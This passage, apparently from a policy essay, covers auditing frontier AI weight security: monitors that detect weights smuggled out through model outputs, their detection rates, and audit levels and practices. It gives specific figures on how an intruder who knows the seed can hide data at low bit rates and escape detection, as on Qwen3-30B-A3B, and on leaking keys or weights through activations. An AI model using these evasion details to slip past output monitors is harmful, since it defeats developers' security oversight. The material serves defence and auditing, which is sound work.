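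The figure of 200 days depends on the size of the file and the volume of traffic. At 0.5% of a terabyte a day, a thief gets 5 gigabytes daily, so stealing a copy compressed to 144 gigabytes would take about 29 days. If the service sent out ten times as much text, the theft would take about three days. The method also assumes that the intruder does not control the checking server, and it does not cover a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. Checking takes less computing than answering because the server can process the finished text in one pass, typically at 3 to 10 times the speed.

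The 2025 work left the choice of alarm to whoever deploys the method, so an audit also has to check which alarm the company uses. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the obvious choice, an alarm that goes off at the first token the 2025 method classes as dangerous. In their main comparison, it went off in every series of honest responses and never during an attack by an intruder who did not know the seed. An alarm for any mismatch would also be useless, because honest servers produced at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of responses, depending on the model.

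Their own method collects weak evidence across many responses. They first measure how often honest responses contain mismatches at wide gaps, using a formula that would also give the 1% limit for the clean sample of 300 sessions. After each response, the monitor then multiplies a running score by a factor that raises or lowers it. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 1%, however long the monitor runs.

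An intruder without the seed set off this alarm after a median of 6 to 14 responses, depending on the model. An intruder who knew the seed could place hidden data only where the totals were nearly tied. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught such an intruder every time at 0.026 hidden bits per token, after a median of 85 responses, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it caught none within 250 responses, even at 0.030 bits per token.

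At 0.030 bits per token, smuggling out the 144-gigabyte copy would take about 38 trillion tokens, but a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400, or nine long answers. An intruder who already had an encrypted copy of the weights might need only the key, which is another reason to keep keys on a chip that never releases them. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise conclude that the method can slow bulk theft but cannot protect small secrets.

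Research access weakens the guarantee in two ways. First, the limit on false alarms holds only while the traffic resembles the honest traffic used for calibration. Safety researchers send unusual prompts, so a research service needs its own calibration. Second, the method checks only tokens, but a research interface may return activations.

A host could rerun activation requests on a trusted machine in the same way and compare the numbers. If honest machines disagree only in the last two of each number's 16 bits, an intruder could hide 2.5 kilobytes in each 20-kilobyte vector, and the 144-gigabyte copy would need about 1.2 terabytes of exported vectors. Exporting that much under the daily allowance of 395 megabytes would take eight years instead of one. The two bits are an assumption, and a host would have to measure the figure on its own machines.

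### Why no audit can rule out another copy

Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so an auditor cannot tell from the production model how many copies somebody has made. Searching finds copies only in places that the auditor knows about and may enter, and checking hashes has the same limitation. If the auditor sends a university a new random number, and the university returns the correct hash of its file with that number added, the university must have had access to the exact file at that moment. But no calculation can show that a site does not have the file.

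Destroying the encryption keys comes closest to ruling out further copies, because it makes every encrypted copy useless, including those nobody has found. Attestation records can give similar assurance about copies still in use. If the key service releases a key only to a machine that proves it is running approved software, and the key has never existed anywhere else, the service's log lists every time anyone decrypted that copy. The auditor still has to trust the hardware, which physical attacks have broken, and trust the approved software not to write the weights out.

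The records also have to cover training. Training produces the weights in readable form, so whoever administered the training machines could have copied them before they were first encrypted. An audit that starts with the production copy doesn't cover that period. For a new model, the developer can encrypt every checkpoint as the training machines write it and log the keys from the first day. For a model that already exists, auditors have to rely on testimony about this period.

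Fingerprints help trace a leak only if a copy turns up and that copy was marked, so the absence of a match is weak evidence that the weights haven't leaked. A leak can start with the production copy or a backup, so those need their own marks, though developers tend to think only of marking the copies they send out.

Some copies of the weights can be discovered only through a person who knows about them, because no scan will find them. The strictest audits that Brundage and colleagues describe include rewards for employees who report theft. Such a reward costs little if nobody claims it.

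A careful auditor would report something like "We found seven copies, matched each to a key record and an owner, and found no sign of others in the following systems." From that list, readers can work out which systems the auditor did not search.

### Choosing an auditor

Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for a company's safety and security as a whole. The last column below applies them to the weights:

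| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor relies on | What it could establish about the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Access to one system, limited documents, the company's own statements | A register exists, and the company says it is complete |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Internal records, interviews, tests of samples | The entries examined match other records |
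| AAL-3 | Years; several million dollars a year | Authority to examine any system or decision | The company's systems hold no unlisted copy, barring sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The same, even if the company is trying to deceive |

Verifying that no more than 60 people can reach the weights means ruling out access by anyone else, which requires AAL-3. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company is not hiding anything, and so could miss a whole storage system that nobody mentioned. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027, if companies and funders invested soon. An audit of weight access alone might reach AAL-3 earlier, because it can leave out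 most of what makes that level hard, such as comprehensive interpretability research on every model.

The company's own security team should run the scans and login tests all year, since an outsider's visit shows only the conditions that month. The team's own assurance is not enough to support the public claim, but the Code does little to require more. Signatories promise regular outside security reviews if their internal expertise is inadequate, and a large developer will probably judge its own expertise adequate.

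A security firm with no stake in the research and no accounts on the models is better suited to the audit than the outside evaluators already working in the building. Those evaluators know the systems, but the audit has to check their accounts too, and nobody should certify a list that includes their own access. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues also require that someone other than the audited company pays for the audit.

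The auditor also needs a rule for when the company withholds a record. If the company has no good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. For the weights, that could mean assuming that anybody might have read an undocumented copy.

### Keeping the auditor from becoming another route

Before the evaluator METR found the bug in its transcript viewer, someone had warned it that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, scanned newly launched services, sent deceptive messages to staff and relied heavily on AI agents to look for weaknesses. An auditor who could read a company's weights would be at least as attractive a target.

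This audit does not require anyone to read the weights, or the auditor to have an account that could open a weight file. The auditor needs hashes, permission lists, key records and byte counts. Company staff can compute the hashes with a program the auditor has inspected, while the auditor watches. A storage scan can be set to return only file names, sizes and locations. To test whether a login works, an employee can type the password.

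The records are still sensitive, because a thief could learn from a complete register which copy is least protected and who owns it. RAND warns in a later report on protecting the ideas behind AI models that such knowledge can leak through conversations and visible screens, which limits on outgoing data do not prevent. The working papers should stay on the company's machines, and the auditor should leave with counts, test results and a list of faults. The lead auditor can also divide the work, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for sensitive audits. One team could check the permission lists while another checks the storage, and only the lead auditor would see both.

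The auditor's user accounts should be listed in the same records as everyone else's, with an owner and an end date. After the audit, someone who did not take part in it should try to log in with those accounts to check that they no longer work.
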